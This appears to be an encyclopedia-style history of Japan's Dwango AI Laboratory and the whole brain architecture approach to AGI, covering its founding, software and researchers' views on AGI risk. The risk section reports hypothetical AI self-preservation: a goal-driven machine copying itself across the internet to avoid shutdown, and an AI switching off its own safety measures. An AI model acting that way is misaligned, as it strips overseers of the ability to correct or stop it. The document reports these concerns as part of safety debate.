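# The Dwango Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Japanese Brain-Inspired AGI Research

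## Why Dwango founded an AGI laboratory, 2012–2014

The Dwango Artificial Intelligence Laboratory was a small research group in Tokyo that worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI) from late 2014 until 2019. Dwango, a Japanese internet and media company best known for a video-sharing site, funded it, and the AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa directed it. Its staff followed the whole brain architecture approach, which tries to build human-like AGI by combining machine-learning modules arranged like the parts of the whole brain, without copying the brain in detail. The laboratory also supported the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (the Initiative), a non-profit with the same aim that Yamakawa and others founded in August 2015.

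An AGI laboratory was an unusual thing for an entertainment company to fund. Part of the explanation is a volunteer movement among Japanese researchers, which by 2014 had an audience but no large sponsor. Another part is a series of matches Dwango organized between computer programs and professional players of shogi, a Japanese game related to chess.

### AGI and deep learning

AGI means an AI system that can learn and solve many kinds of problem, including ones its designers did not foresee, while "narrow" AI does one job. The Future of Life Institute's *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an edited interview with Yamakawa, says that separate narrow systems could search the internet, drive a car or play a video game, but no single system could do all three. Ben Goertzel, an American-Brazilian researcher who helped to build the international AGI community, said that even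 a large collection of narrow systems would not amount to AGI. His test, according to a report from a Tokyo conference in Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), was whether a system could take on problems unknown to its programmer, for instance by learning to drive trucks and motorcycles as well as cars.

For most of the field's history, artificial general intelligence was a distant ambition, but around 2013 deep learning made it look less distant. A neural network is a program made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit combines the numbers it receives from the layer below and passes a result upwards, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. In image recognition, the lower layers come to respond to simple features such as edges and the higher ones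 to whole objects, without a programmer having to describe those features.

In its 2017 AI white paper, IPA, the Japanese government's agency for promoting information technology, traced the main steps in the rise of deep learning. In 2006, Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto found a way to make deep networks more accurate. Deep learning won a speech-recognition competition in 2011 and, by a wide margin, the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs name the objects in photographs. In 2013, Google bought the company that Hinton had started with students. Early in 2014 it bought DeepMind, a London firm whose declared goal was AGI.

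Traditional AI manipulated symbols according to rules that people wrote down. It did well at "adult" skills such as logic and calculation, but badly at things a small child learns without instruction, such as recognising objects and moving them about, because nobody can say exactly how they do them. Researchers call this mismatch Moravec's paradox. In Future of Life Institute's *Full Transcript* (2017), the long version of the same interview, Yamakawa said that deep learning had supplied the childlike skills and that the main remaining problem was how to connect them with the adult ones. This implied that the parts existed or soon would, and Yamakawa and his colleagues proposed to base the architecture for combining them on the brain.

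### The Japanese AGI movement

Yamakawa came to this after more than twenty years in industrial research. He found the symbolic AI of the 1980s unconvincing and studied physics instead, then switched to neural networks for a doctorate at the University of Tokyo. His 1992 thesis was on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a reward signal. He then joined Fujitsu Laboratories, where he worked on connecting and stacking several neural networks. He writes in *人工知能が人類を超える時、何が起きるのか* ("What happens when artificial intelligence surpasses humanity?"; Yamakawa, 2015) that he already wanted then to create an intelligence with the creativity of the human brain.

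From about 2007, well before he had any connection with Dwango, Yamakawa also took part in a shogi project with the Brain Science Institute of RIKEN, a national research organisation, that used neuroscience experiments to study how professionals choose a move by intuition. In a later conversation in Dentsu-ho, the online magazine of the advertising company Dentsu, he recalled that programs of the day could go through hundreds of millions of possible moves but judged them poorly, while a professional considered one or two lines and judged them very well.

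He traced his AGI organising in Japan to the fifth international AGI conference, chaired by Goertzel, which he attended in Oxford in 2012. Others in Japan were also becoming interested in AGI. *AGI in Japan, 2014* (Arakawa, 2014), a chronicle of these early activities, identifies a Fujitsu symposium of September 2012 as the first public presentation on AGI in the country. Its subject was the technological singularity, the idea that machines able to improve their own designs would soon far surpass human intelligence. A popular Japanese book on the singularity, *The 2045 Problem*, came out at the start of 2013. That July, some members of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the country's main learned society in the field, began meeting monthly in Tokyo to read a technical volume on AGI. The group had about twenty members a year later and eventually became an official JSAI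 interest group.

The same summer, Yamakawa began the discussions that led to Dwango's laboratory. He talked with Yuji Ichisugi of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) and Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo about whether advances in deep learning and neuroscience had made brain-like AI feasible. On 19 December 2013 they held the first open seminar on "whole brain architecture". Arakawa explained the name by saying that some existing models were inspired by one part of the brain, such as the cortex or the hippocampus, whereas the organisers wanted to learn from all of it and thought this was the quickest way to AGI.

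Ichisugi made a case for the programme at the JSAI's annual conference in May 2014, in *Feasibility of the Artificial General Intelligence* (Ichisugi, 2014). The paper starts from Japan's low birth rate, ageing population and limited resources. Ichisugi argued that automation could make up for the lost productivity, but only if machines could do tasks that people had thought only humans could do, and that working out the architecture of the human brain was a promising route to such machines. Ichisugi added that AGI carried risks and would need regulation.

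By the middle of 2014, the seminars in Tokyo were drawing about 200 people, but the AGI session at the JSAI conference drew only a little over 50 of more than a thousand participants. Arakawa wrote in July 2014 that the research was still "grass-root" and had no major funding from the government or large companies, though it gained a corporate sponsor within a few months.

### Dwango and the shogi matches

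Nobuo Kawakami, an engineering graduate of Kyoto University born in 1968, founded Dwango in 1997. The company began with online games and later sold mobile-phone ringtones. In December 2006 it launched Niconico, a video site where users comment on the videos they watch. On 1 October 2014 Dwango merged with the publisher Kadokawa under a new holding company, Kadokawa Dwango Corporation. Dwango thus had money, engineers and a large online audience, and the events it offered that audience included shogi matches between humans and computers.

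Shogi is harder for a computer than chess because players can return captured pieces to the board as their own, which multiplies the possible moves. Dwango's shogi contest, the Denō-sen ("Electronic King War"), began on 14 January 2012, when the program Bonkras beat Kunio Yonenaga, the retired former champion who chaired the Japan Shogi Association, as Asiajin's *The first top pro vs computer Shogi/Japanese chess match* (2012) reported that month. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that Dwango had hosted the contest since 2010 and that AI had caught up with the top player in 2014, but neither date is quite right. For the first, he may have had in mind a 2010 match, separate from the Denō-sen, in which Akara, a program built by university researchers, beat a leading woman professional.

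The contest expanded in March and April 2013, when five active professionals each played a different program, with Niconico as sponsor and broadcaster. The professionals won one game, drew one and lost three. The last to lose was Hiroyuki Miura, who played in the professional league's highest class. His opponent ran on 667 processors and examined about 280 million positions a second. For the next series, in March and April 2014, the organisers limited each program to a single six-core processor, prohibited software changes after a qualifying tournament and let the professionals practise against the programs. The programs still won four of the five games. In July one of the defeated players, Tatsuya Sugai, had a rematch under longer time limits and resigned after nearly twenty hours.

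These results support the trend Yamakawa described but fall short of his claim about the top player. Yoshiharu Habu and Akira Watanabe, who held five major titles between them, did not play in the 2014 series, though Habu told a newspaper that the programs had looked extraordinarily strong. No program beat a reigning holder of the Meijin title, one of the most prestigious in the game, until Ponanza did in 2017, according to the Government of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence*.

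### How Kawakami came to pay for AGI

Yamakawa has given at least two accounts of the founding, which differ in emphasis. In the 2015 interview, he said briefly that Kawakami, then Dwango's chairman, came to the third whole brain architecture seminar and took an interest in the idea, which led to the laboratory. In the Future of Life Institute interview two years later, Yamakawa began with the shogi matches. Kawakami had watched it become steadily harder for professionals to win, and this, together with his experience as a manager, started him thinking about an AI laboratory. Kawakami attended the seminar in 2014, and Yamakawa then received an offer to run the laboratory.

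The two accounts are compatible and probably explain different things. Victories by shogi programs could persuade a company chairman that computers were overtaking experts and that he should have a laboratory. But shogi programs are very narrow AI, so their victories gave him no reason to choose AGI, let alone brain-inspired AGI. According to Yamakawa, that choice came from the seminar. Yamakawa is the only source for the link between the matches and the laboratory. He was well placed to know, but he was describing the chairman's thinking three years later, as the director the chairman had hired.

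Kawakami gave a somewhat different account in his 2020 column *AI時代の教育はどうなるか* ("What will become of education in the age of AI?") for the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan. He looked back to about 2015, when he was preparing to open N High School, the Kadokawa Dwango group's online school. Scientists described the human neocortex as having six layers, but computer networks could easily have many more, and results kept showing that deeper networks learned more accurately. Researchers told him of a growing feeling that AI research no longer needed to refer to the brain.

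Kawakami concluded from this that a finished theory of how neural networks learn would apply to every kind of intelligence, machine or human, with human education as one small and rather peculiar case. Schools could then measure what a pupil knew and predict fairly precisely how many hours of which study the pupil needed to reach a given level, much as one installs an application on a computer. He thought this would require digital lessons and tests, and some monitoring of pupils' bodies, starting with eye-tracking on smartphones. One of his engineers suggested that eye movements in the first five seconds of reading a question might be enough to predict whether the pupil could answer it.

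The column does not mention the laboratory, and he wrote it six years after the founding, so it is weak evidence of what he wanted in 2014. It does show that he was interested in intelligence in general, and in theory as well as products. It also shows that within about a year of the founding, researchers were telling him that using the brain as a guide, the laboratory's central premise, was going out of fashion. He remained interested in AI itself. When he gave up the chairmanship of Dwango in December 2017 to become a director and chief technology officer, he said he would concentrate on new technology, including Niconico, AI and education (Hodgkins 2017, *Dwango Chairman Nobuo Kawakami Steps Down, Takes Up New Position as Director*). Kyoto University's short biography of him, *略歴書*, also lists AI and education among the new businesses he was developing.

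Yamakawa's reasons are much better documented. They were partly national, and in a 2015 interview he said he very much wanted Japan not to fall behind the rest of the world in AI. Google could use better AI to earn more from advertising and put the money back into research, on a budget that observers already estimated at more than a trillion yen. Japan had not produced an internet company that could turn progress in AI so directly into profit. Its traditional strength in careful, hand-built engineering also offered little protection. A firm could once lead the market by perfecting a face recognition system, but deep learning could recognise objects of all kinds, which made an advantage in one speciality harder to keep. On this view, the competition was moving towards general-purpose AI, and a country that waited might not catch up.

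### The laboratory at its start

Yamakawa dates the founding to October 2014, the month of the Kadokawa merger. The public launch seems to have come in November, which would explain why both months appear in accounts of the laboratory's origin. In summer 2015, Yamakawa summarised the laboratory's purpose as helping to leave behind an AI useful to the next generation, above all by speeding up science and so helping with problems such as climate change and food supply.

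According to Yamakawa, Dwango set no profit target and treated the laboratory as a long-term investment. Small teams did the work. He said AGI was a technical goal that did not directly produce economic benefits, and admitted that the founders had expected AI to advance, but not as explosively as it did. He called the laboratory a "flagship" that would attract talented people with a real interest in AI and encourage collaboration with universities.

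In its first year, the laboratory mainly brought people together. Matsuo and Ichisugi, the other two founders of the seminars, became visiting researchers while keeping their posts at the University of Tokyo and AIST, so the laboratory gave the existing movement an institutional base more than it created a new team. In 2015, Yamakawa also became a visiting researcher at AIST's new AI centre and a visiting professor at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo. That university later opened a centre with AGI as its main research theme. The centre's staff list (UEC Artificial Intelligence eXploration Research Center, 2016) included Satoshi Kurihara, a former chief editor at the JSAI who was also a visiting researcher at Dwango's laboratory.

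## Building AGI from brain-like modules, 2014–2018

The laboratory's technical work followed an approach that Yamakawa and other founders of the Initiative defined in 2014 and 2015, which was to create a human-like AGI by "learning from the architecture of the entire brain". Yamakawa described this to the Future of Life Institute as an engineering method that used the brain's wiring as a rough guide and did not require fully understanding the brain.

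Whole brain architecture (WBA) is different from whole brain emulation, which would copy a brain in enough detail for the copy to behave like the original. The Initiative had to deal with the comparison early on. *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (2015), the programme for its session at BICA 2015, a conference on brain-inspired AI, includes a panel called "Is WBA whole brain simulation?"

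Yamakawa's approach needed only a middle-scale connectome, which shows the connections between regions or groups of neurons. Emulation would need far more data. Neuroscience News' *World’s Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue* reports that to map one cubic millimetre of brain, researchers cut the tissue into more than 25,000 slices and traced over 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses, the points where cells connect. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman review two decades of such mapping and expect AI to help work out what "understanding" the brain should mean.

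In lecture slides from January 2017, Yamakawa presented the whole brain architecture as an extension of the idea behind the neocognitron to the entire brain. The neocognitron, an early image-recognition network, had layers of "simple" and "complex" cells based on those in the visual cortex. Engineers who learn from nature usually borrow one component, such as a quieter train pantograph modelled on an owl, and Yamakawa wondered whether there was any precedent for borrowing the design of a whole system. He conceded that fidelity to the brain could constrain an engineering product, but he hoped the brain would offer guidance on how to put a large system together.

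### From brain regions to a working agent

The programme's central hypothesis was that the brain works by combining learning machines, each with a well-defined function, in a fixed arrangement. If so, people could build a general intelligence at or above the human level by combining artificial learning machines in a similar way. In their 2015 conference paper *Design and Development of a Generic Software Platform for Cognitive Computing*, Takahashi, Itaya and colleagues described the project's main mission as testing this hypothesis by building such a system. They expected this to require steady work over about ten years.

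Developers start by dividing the brain coarsely into organs such as the neocortex, hippocampus and basal ganglia, and add detail only where they need it. They then choose a learning method for each part. Yamakawa paired the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, with deep learning. He paired the basal ganglia, a group of structures deeper in the brain, with reinforcement learning, because researchers link them to learning from delayed feedback. He also cited work that models the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, as a perceptron, a simple network that adds up weighted inputs and adjusts the weights when its output is wrong.

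The neocortex, which has about 14 billion neurons, mattered most. Yamakawa thought that deep learning could partly explain about half of its functions. In an October 2016 article, he pointed out that nearly the same six-layered circuit repeats throughout the neocortex, while each area's function varies with its inputs and outputs, which is roughly how a general learning algorithm behaves. He suggested, for the sake of argument, that the work of matching methods to the brain was already one-third complete.

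The remaining steps are to connect the modules along the routes in the connectome and to train the assembled agent in an environment where it can sense, act and receive rewards. *Whole brain architecture development based on connectomes*, a 2017 paper from the laboratory by Mizutani, Ueno and colleagues, presents a design for a simulated mouse on this plan, loosely following an experiment on touch in real mice. The mouse has to find a reward in a Y-shaped maze. Just before the fork, it crosses one of two floor textures that indicate which arm holds the reward. The simulator picks the texture at random with equal probability. A wall at the fork hides the reward, so the mouse cannot find it by sight.

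The mouse has a 227 × 227-pixel camera on its head for sight and a 10 × 10-pixel camera at its feet as a substitute for touch. The second camera shows bumps in the floor as shades of grey, from 0 for flat to 255 for the most raised. The modules representing the brain's visual and touch areas are convolutional networks, which scan each image for the same small patterns everywhere and turn it into features. The features go to a module representing the basal ganglia, which chooses whether to turn left, turn right or go forward. This module uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the future reward from each action in each situation. The program updates these estimates after each trial according to the reward, so that over many trials the mouse should learn which way to turn for each texture.

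The example illustrates the method but hardly tests it. An engineer could think of connecting two image networks to one reinforcement learner without looking at a brain, and the paper reports no learning scores or tests of general ability. It proposes comparing virtual mice with real ones on standard laboratory tasks, such as finding a hidden platform in a pool of water, using measures such as the time they take to reach the goal.

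### Why use the brain as a plan?

Yamakawa's main engineering argument was that following the brain's architecture would speed up development. Machine-learning modules can be combined in so many ways that searching for a good combination would be difficult. Ten modules, for instance, have 90 possible one-way connections between them. If each connection can be present or absent, there are 2⁹⁰ possible wirings, or about 10²⁷, and Yamakawa had hundreds of modules in mind. Using the connectome as a constraint removes most of these options at the start. *The whole brain architecture approach* (Yamakawa, 2021) makes the same argument, again starting from the vast design space.

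Software engineers normally break a program's purpose into functions and write a component for each. This does not work for AGI, because nobody can list all its purposes in advance. The brain is the only known general intelligence and already has distinct parts, so researchers can use its divisions instead of inventing their own. They can also use it as a plan for the whole system before the parts are ready. Yamakawa compared this with the Benz Patent-Motorwagen of 1886, an early car that took its layout from existing three-wheeled vehicles.

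With a common plan, separate teams could each work on one brain region. AI researchers had designed many cognitive architectures, which specify an intelligent agent's components and their connections, but had struggled to combine their efforts. Yamakawa thought they would agree more readily on the brain as a shared model. If every team followed its layout from the start, their modules should be easier to join later, and everyone could see which functions were still missing. A shared preference for the more brain-like option would also keep the teams' designs from diverging in a large project. He thought a brain-like AGI would be easier for humans to live with, too.

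The argument that following the brain's layout would speed up AGI development depends on that layout suiting computers as well as animals. If it does not, following it excludes better designs along with bad ones. The claim about teamwork depends less on this assumption, since even an imperfect common plan can help people divide up work.

### Unknown functions and modules that do not fit

Neuroscientists do not know exactly what most brain regions compute, which makes it hard to choose a module for each. Yamakawa wrote in his 2016 article that understanding the brain well enough to copy its mechanisms would probably take many years. He blamed a gap between studies of the whole brain's behaviour and studies of a few neurons, but thought that new methods were closing it. In animal experiments, researchers could by then record about 1,000 neurons in one region at once and control their activity.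 Meanwhile, developers could use provisional models of the brain as hints.

Mizutani and colleagues had a stronger reply, at least for the neocortex. They argued that an area's function depends mainly on which areas it receives signals from and sends signals to. A general learning module in the right place might then acquire the right function without anyone specifying it. But the argument doesn't apply as easily to the hippocampus or the basal ganglia, where someone still has to choose a suitable algorithm. A connection map also shows only how strongly two areas connect, not what signals pass between them.

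Modules that work well separately may fail when combined. When one module learns, its outputs change, and other modules that had adapted to the old outputs may stop working. Takahashi and colleagues drew a solution from brain development. In the visual system, the lower areas settle first, which gives the higher areas stable signals to learn from. Developers could likewise train modules in a planned order, or curriculum. Their paper made support for such curricula a requirement for the project's software but did not demonstrate one. *A whole brain probabilistic generative model*, a later paper, proposed an architecture that would allow developers to train the modules together.

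Takahashi and colleagues also acknowledged that joining modules might not produce any new ability. Some photo-captioning systems had joined an image network to a language network, but those had only two parts. They wrote that a convincing case would need several examples in which two modules, or preferably three or more, in a brain-like arrangement did something that none of them could do alone.

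### The Initiative and the laboratory

The project needed more people than the laboratory employed, and the Initiative, founded in August 2015, set out to find them. Yamakawa chaired it, with Matsuo and RIKEN researcher Koichi Takahashi as deputies. Its stated mission was "to promote the open development of whole brain architecture", so that human-friendly AGI would become a public good. *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (Arakawa and Yamakawa, 2016) lists seminars, hackathons, educational materials and software platforms among the organization's activities.

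The laboratory supported the Initiative and also developed technology itself. The Initiative was meant to concentrate on promotion, because Yamakawa did not want it to serve anyone's private project. In practice, the two organisations shared many of their people. All four researchers who wrote the 2017 paper on the simulated mouse, for example, listed both as affiliations.

The Initiative held its first hackathon in September 2015. The winners modelled how place cells develop and presented the work at BICA 2015 that November. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that become active when an animal is in a particular location. By October 2016, the organisers had filled two sessions with ten talks at an international conference on neural networks, according to the programme from the Asia Pacific Neural Network Society. The subjects ranged from emotion to robot arms, and some had little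 to do with joining modules.

In one of the talks, *Whole Brain Architecture Approach Is a Feasible Way* (2016), Yamakawa, Osawa and Matsuo identified the main remaining problem as solving problems flexibly by combining highly reusable knowledge. In his slides, Yamakawa contrasted this with a "big switch" AI, which selects a separately trained system for each task and so cannot use in one task what it learned in another. An AGI would have to transfer knowledge between tasks, but the simulated mouse had only one task, so it could not show whether a brain-like arrangement helped.

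### BriCA

The first step was BriCA (Brain-inspired Computing Architecture), software for joining modules. A team from RIKEN, Keio University, the laboratory and a company called Open Collector presented version 0 in 2015. The team wrote its own software because existing robot software handled nested modules and training curricula poorly, and data-analysis software was weak at running in real time.

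A BriCA module has input ports, output ports, an internal state and an update interval. At each update, it copies in the latest values from the modules connected to it, computes a result and then makes that result available to other modules. Because a module reads or writes shared data only at the beginning and end of this cycle, many modules can compute at the same time. They exchange lists of numbers, much as a bundle of nerve fibres carries the firing rates of many neurons. This common format lets a developer, in principle, replace one module with another that does the same job.

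The team demonstrated BriCA in a maze like those in dungeon-exploration games, using it to run CITTA, a cognitive architecture that Yamakawa had helped design in 1998. The demonstration showed that BriCA could run an existing design, but the paper reports no test of general ability.

Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, so Takahashi and colleagues wanted delays between modules of no more than 10 microseconds, 1% of the shortest interval between firings. They measured a delay of about 0.1 microseconds for an empty message between modules in the same process. The limit would be much harder to meet in a brain-sized system. The team assumed that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and matching that would require around 100,000 processor cores, all exchanging data within 10 microseconds.

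Version 1 of BriCA followed in 2016. Its tutorial, *Introduction*, gives an image-captioning system from Stanford University as its example of what the software is for. Takahashi and colleagues had hoped to go beyond two-part systems of that kind.

### Life in Silico and the turn to hobbyists

The laboratory's Life in Silico program connects learning agents to three-dimensional worlds in the game engine Unity, where they can be trained and tested. In *A Game-Engine-Based Learning Environment Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2016), Nakamura and Yamakawa argued that AGI research needed varied and realistic environments, which game engines could now provide cheaply. They also hoped that non-experts would take up the research as a hobby, and wrote of a "Democratization of AGI". Yamakawa's slides describe the program as a simulator for the 1,000 days in which an AI grows to the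 age of three. Because the program only provided an environment for agents, it was not itself evidence of general ability.

The comparison with a small child also guided the laboratory's work on intuitive physics, the sense of how objects behave that infants acquire without being taught. Yamakawa credited Josh Tenenbaum's group at MIT with starting this line of research, and thought that an AI would not grow as a human does unless it acquired this knowledge as infants do. In *Intuitive Physics with Crane Games* (2017), Yamakawa, Nakamura and colleagues found that researchers were studying three abilities separately: recognizing objects' properties, understanding physical laws and choosing actions. They judged that even all three together would reach only the level of a baby several months old.

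The team proposed a virtual version of the arcade crane game, in which players try to pick up prizes with a claw, as a platform for studying how physical intuition develops. The game combines the problems of judging how an object will move and acting on that judgement. The team tried it with a simple learning agent to identify questions for further research, not to measure general ability.

The laboratory had introduced Life in Silico at a hackathon in April 2016 that drew about 150 participants. Dwango (2018) described the program and an "Artificial Life Hackathon", in which people competed at customising its creatures, as the beginning of the company's research on artificial life.

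The April event was a success at a difficult time for the Initiative, which had been looking abroad for collaborators because it could not find enough researchers in Japan. In 2015, some of its members had discussed with foreign colleagues founding an organisation to counter the development of AGI by large companies such as Google. The launch of OpenAI, then a non-profit with much the same purpose, seems to have ended those talks. DeepMind was advancing so quickly that people in the Initiative worried it would reach AGI first, and by a somewhat similar route.

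The Initiative had planned for the long term, but after April it turned to hobbyist engineers. In July 2016 it held a hackathon on PredNet, a neural network that learns by predicting the next frames of a video, and created a developer community called SIG-WBA. Members talked online and met every other Wednesday. The second annual hackathon ran for three days in October. Yamakawa wanted a community of 10,000 engineers. The seminars' Facebook group then had about 3,600 members.

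The same companies soon offered hobbyists other platforms. Microsoft released a free version of Minecraft for AI experiments in July 2016, and DeepMind opened its own virtual world on 3 December, as Scientific American reported. OpenAI and Facebook released platforms as well. Naoya Arakawa, who worked on the Initiative's programme, welcomed these releases that December but noted that people were needed to check them all. Arakawa also admitted that the Initiative had yet to develop the connectome-based architecture at the core of its approach, which it needed to attract researchers and engineers. It had software for joining modules and a virtual world to put them in, but no detailed plan for how to join them.

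### The connectome-based architecture

The laboratory offered such a plan in 2017, in the paper by Mizutani and colleagues that also describes the simulated mouse. The team started with rodents because neuroscientists have rich data on them and the structures behind higher brain functions are similar in rodents and humans. Their main source was the Allen Institute's atlas of connections in the mouse brain, a database of 2,279 experiments in which researchers injected a tracer into part of a mouse's brain and recorded where it spread.

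Mizutani and colleagues selected 104 of the atlas's 295 regions, from the neocortex, thalamus, basal ganglia and hippocampus. They compiled a table of the connection strengths from each region to every other, estimating each strength from the number of voxels (the small cubes that make up a three-dimensional image) that the tracer had stained in the target region.

To arrange the layers of a deep network, the designers needed to know the direction of each connection as well as its strength, that is, whether it carries signals up or down the cortical hierarchy. They borrowed a method from research on monkeys that tells the two directions apart by where the stained cells lie within the layers of the cortex. They gave a sample analysis of 38 cortical areas, for which they picked suitable experiments at random.

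Developers could write the resulting architecture in BriCA's description language, run the modules in BriCA and put the agent into Life in Silico. This design connected all the laboratory's main tools. The simulated mouse used little of it, having modules only for vision, touch and the basal ganglia.

Hayami, Negishi and colleagues continued this work at the laboratory with *Top-down and bottom-up classification between areas in mouse cerebral cortex* (2018). They calculated connection strengths and hierarchies from the Allen Institute's data and found that the results agreed with earlier studies of well-known connections. This agreement supported the map's anatomical accuracy, but the study did not test general ability or show whether modules that followed the map would learn better than modules arranged differently.

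## AGI risk, research ethics and the Miyazaki demonstration, 2015–2018

While the laboratory developed its software, Yamakawa and his colleagues also discussed how AGI might affect society and whether it could threaten humanity's survival. Most of these discussions took place outside the laboratory, in JSAI, the Initiative and government meetings. They attracted far less attention than a few minutes of television in November 2016, when the film director Hayao Miyazaki told Dwango's chairman that an animation made with AI was an insult to life.

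### From reading group to SIG-AGI

The group that began reading about AGI in July 2013 soon had contacts abroad. *AGI Japan Meeting No 2* (2013) describes how one member surprised the others by bringing Ben Goertzel to the second meeting. In May 2014, JSAI's journal published a set of articles on AGI (*Artificial Intelligence Vol. 29 No. 3*, 2014), including a report on the group's activities by Yamakawa and Ryutaro Ichise, a researcher at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo. A panel on AGI and the film *Transcendence* at JSAI's conference that month drew a few dozen people and discussed social questions, according to *AGI in Japan, 2014*.

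JSAI officially recognised the group in September 2015 as its special interest group on artificial general intelligence (SIG-AGI). Yamakawa and Ichise had done most of the work to set it up. SIG-AGI's (2015) announcement of its founding symposium lists Yamakawa as chair and Ichise as lead organiser. Naoya Arakawa, by then at the laboratory, was one of the two other officers, so half the officers came from the laboratory. At the symposium, on 30 September, Goertzel spoke about whether an AGI needs a body, and Ichise reviewed the state of the research.

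The first two papers at SIG-AGI's first workshop were about society. In *汎用人工知能と社会* ("Artificial general intelligence and society"), Seiichiro Sakurai (2015) argued that machines were certain to win a race against human workers, and that AGI researchers and social scientists would have to redesign society together. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Ema (2015) wrote that people from outside the field should take part in the research from an early stage, and that researchers should start managing risks and talking to the public about them before a crisis.

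The group continued to combine technical and social questions. For JSAI's 2017 conference it invited papers on AGI and its effects on society. It also held three workshops that year, and its Facebook group passed 2,000 members, according to *AGI in Japan, 2017* (2017).

### Ichisugi's case for regulation

Ichisugi had called for controls on AGI in the same 2014 paper that proposed basing it on the brain. He expected an artificial brain to be about as good as a human one at discovering knowledge and solving problems, and to learn common sense if it grew up among people in a robot body. Its speed and memory would depend only on how much its makers spent on hardware. He was more worried that it would have no natural lifespan and could easily modify or copy itself.

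His first remedy was inherent safety, the industrial engineering principle of making a machine less dangerous in itself, for instance by reducing the energy of its moving parts. For AI, this meant that robots on the market should have no more ability to move, learn and reason than their work required. He also wanted governments to treat highly intelligent robots as hazardous objects and potential weapons, and to regulate their development, manufacture and possession. He was concerned about both accidents and deliberate misuse.

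He returned to the subject in a talk in September 2015. Dentsu-ho reported that he saw no danger of AI wiping out humanity in the short term, while it was still a tool, but thought someone might use it to dominate the world. He thought that later, an AI more intelligent than humans might switch off all its own safety measures. Ichisugi did not think machines could become humanity's successors if humans died out, because they lacked the resilience of living things.

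### Yamakawa's argument about the number of actors

In 2015, Yamakawa's view of the danger was close to that of well-known Western writers. He took seriously a warning by Steve Omohundro, an American AI researcher, that a machine given a simple goal such as winning at chess might copy itself over the internet so that nobody could switch it off, or try to take over more computers. Yamakawa also agreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that people needed to work out how to control AI before it surpassed them.

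Yamakawa's emphasis had changed by April 2017, when he told the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, that the greatest existential risk (a risk to humanity's survival) was growth in the number of decision-makers able to destroy everyone. The laboratory's website was by then also discussing existential risk, using Easter Island as an analogy. Yamakawa said that people with bamboo spears in a large field are very unlikely to wipe each other out, but people with bombs in a small room are in far more danger because any one of them can kill them all. He added that ten people in that room might be able to watch and trust one another, but ten billion could not.

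Yamakawa thought technology was making the world effectively smaller and weapons more powerful. Defences would also improve, but he expected them to usually come after the weapons they were meant to stop, leaving periods when humanity could not protect itself. Advanced AI would increase the danger by helping more people make such weapons, and would increase it further if AI systems began making decisions themselves.

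Yamakawa suggested using the number of such actors to calculate a "half-life" for humanity. He mentioned a model with 10 million people but did not work it out. If, for illustration, each of them had a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying humanity in any year, independently of the others, the total risk would be about 1% a year. The chance of surviving *t* years would be roughly e^(−0.01*t*), which falls to one half after about 69 years. With ten billion actors, as in his crowded room, the half-life would be about 25 days.

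The half-life is inversely proportional to both the number of actors and the risk from each, and nobody knows that risk. Defences matter just as much. If they stopped nine attempts out of ten, the half-life would rise from 69 years to about 690. Yamakawa recognised that such factors would complicate the calculation and was unsure how valuable it would be. The model is more useful for showing why he worried about the number of actors, since a large enough group will probably contain someone untrustworthy even if almost everyone in it can be trusted.

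### Forecasts and a shared future

Yamakawa thought there was little time to prepare. In a survey by Bostrom and others around 2011–12, he had estimated that human-level AGI would arrive in 2023. The Initiative's official target was about 2030, the average of its members' estimates. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted an AI equal to one person by 2029 and one equal to all of humanity around 2045. Yamakawa was inclined to accept the first date, but thought the second step might take days or months instead of 16 years.

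He based this partly on shogi, where steady work by one or a few programmers had taken programs from the level of the best players to well beyond it in only a few years. AGI would attract far more money. It could also do AI research itself, so its owners could run many artificial researchers around the clock. He allowed that a bottleneck, such as the electricity needed to run them, could slow this. The shogi comparison supports an estimate of years, so his much shorter estimate depends on AGI automating research.

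In July 2015, Yamakawa had described the future he hoped for as an "ecosystem of shared intelligent agents", or EcSIA, made up of augmented humans and various public AIs. A superintelligence would balance the happiness of all humans against the survival of humanity, goals he thought could conflict. People might be happier if they were all alike and got on well, but a uniform population is easier to wipe out. In a diverse population, some people would have to live in ways that are hard for them. Humans would still control the system's basic direction even though no human would fully understand it, but Yamakawa did not explain how this control would work.

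He also held, as "a very personal view", that intelligence itself deserved to survive, whether in humans, AI or other forms of life. If humanity's purpose were to spread intelligence through space, he said, existential risk would fall dramatically. He acknowledged that this would mean "abandoning humanity". His view lowers the risk only by changing what has to survive, and it makes AI a successor to humanity, a role Ichisugi thought AI could not fill.

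### Would brain-like, open AGI be safer?

Yamakawa made two claims about the safety of the whole brain architecture approach. The first was that an AI modelled on the brain would more easily come to share human behaviour and values, and would be easier for people to communicate with. An AI that looked after children, for example, would need to understand their feelings. He thought this amounted to what the Future of Life Institute called value alignment, or making an AI's goals match those of people.

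Yamakawa's own 2015 interview contains a serious objection: the first human-level AGI would resemble a brain if the approach succeeded, he said, but the resemblance would not necessarily last once AI systems began designing their successors. If that stage could follow within days or months, as he said in 2017, the likeness might disappear soon after it began to matter. It could still help if people used the first AGI to make later systems safe, but they would need a plan for doing so. He later developed a similar idea in *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* (2024), which presents brain-like AGI as a bridge between people and a superintelligence that need not resemble them.

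A brain-like layout also does not guarantee good values. Ichisugi wrote that engineers had no need to copy human emotions and desires, which evolved to help animals reproduce, and should instead design the reward system to make the machine useful and keep its drive for self-preservation weak. On that view, the machine's safety would come from its differences from a brain. Yamakawa's own risk argument supports this view, since the people in his small room all have human brains.

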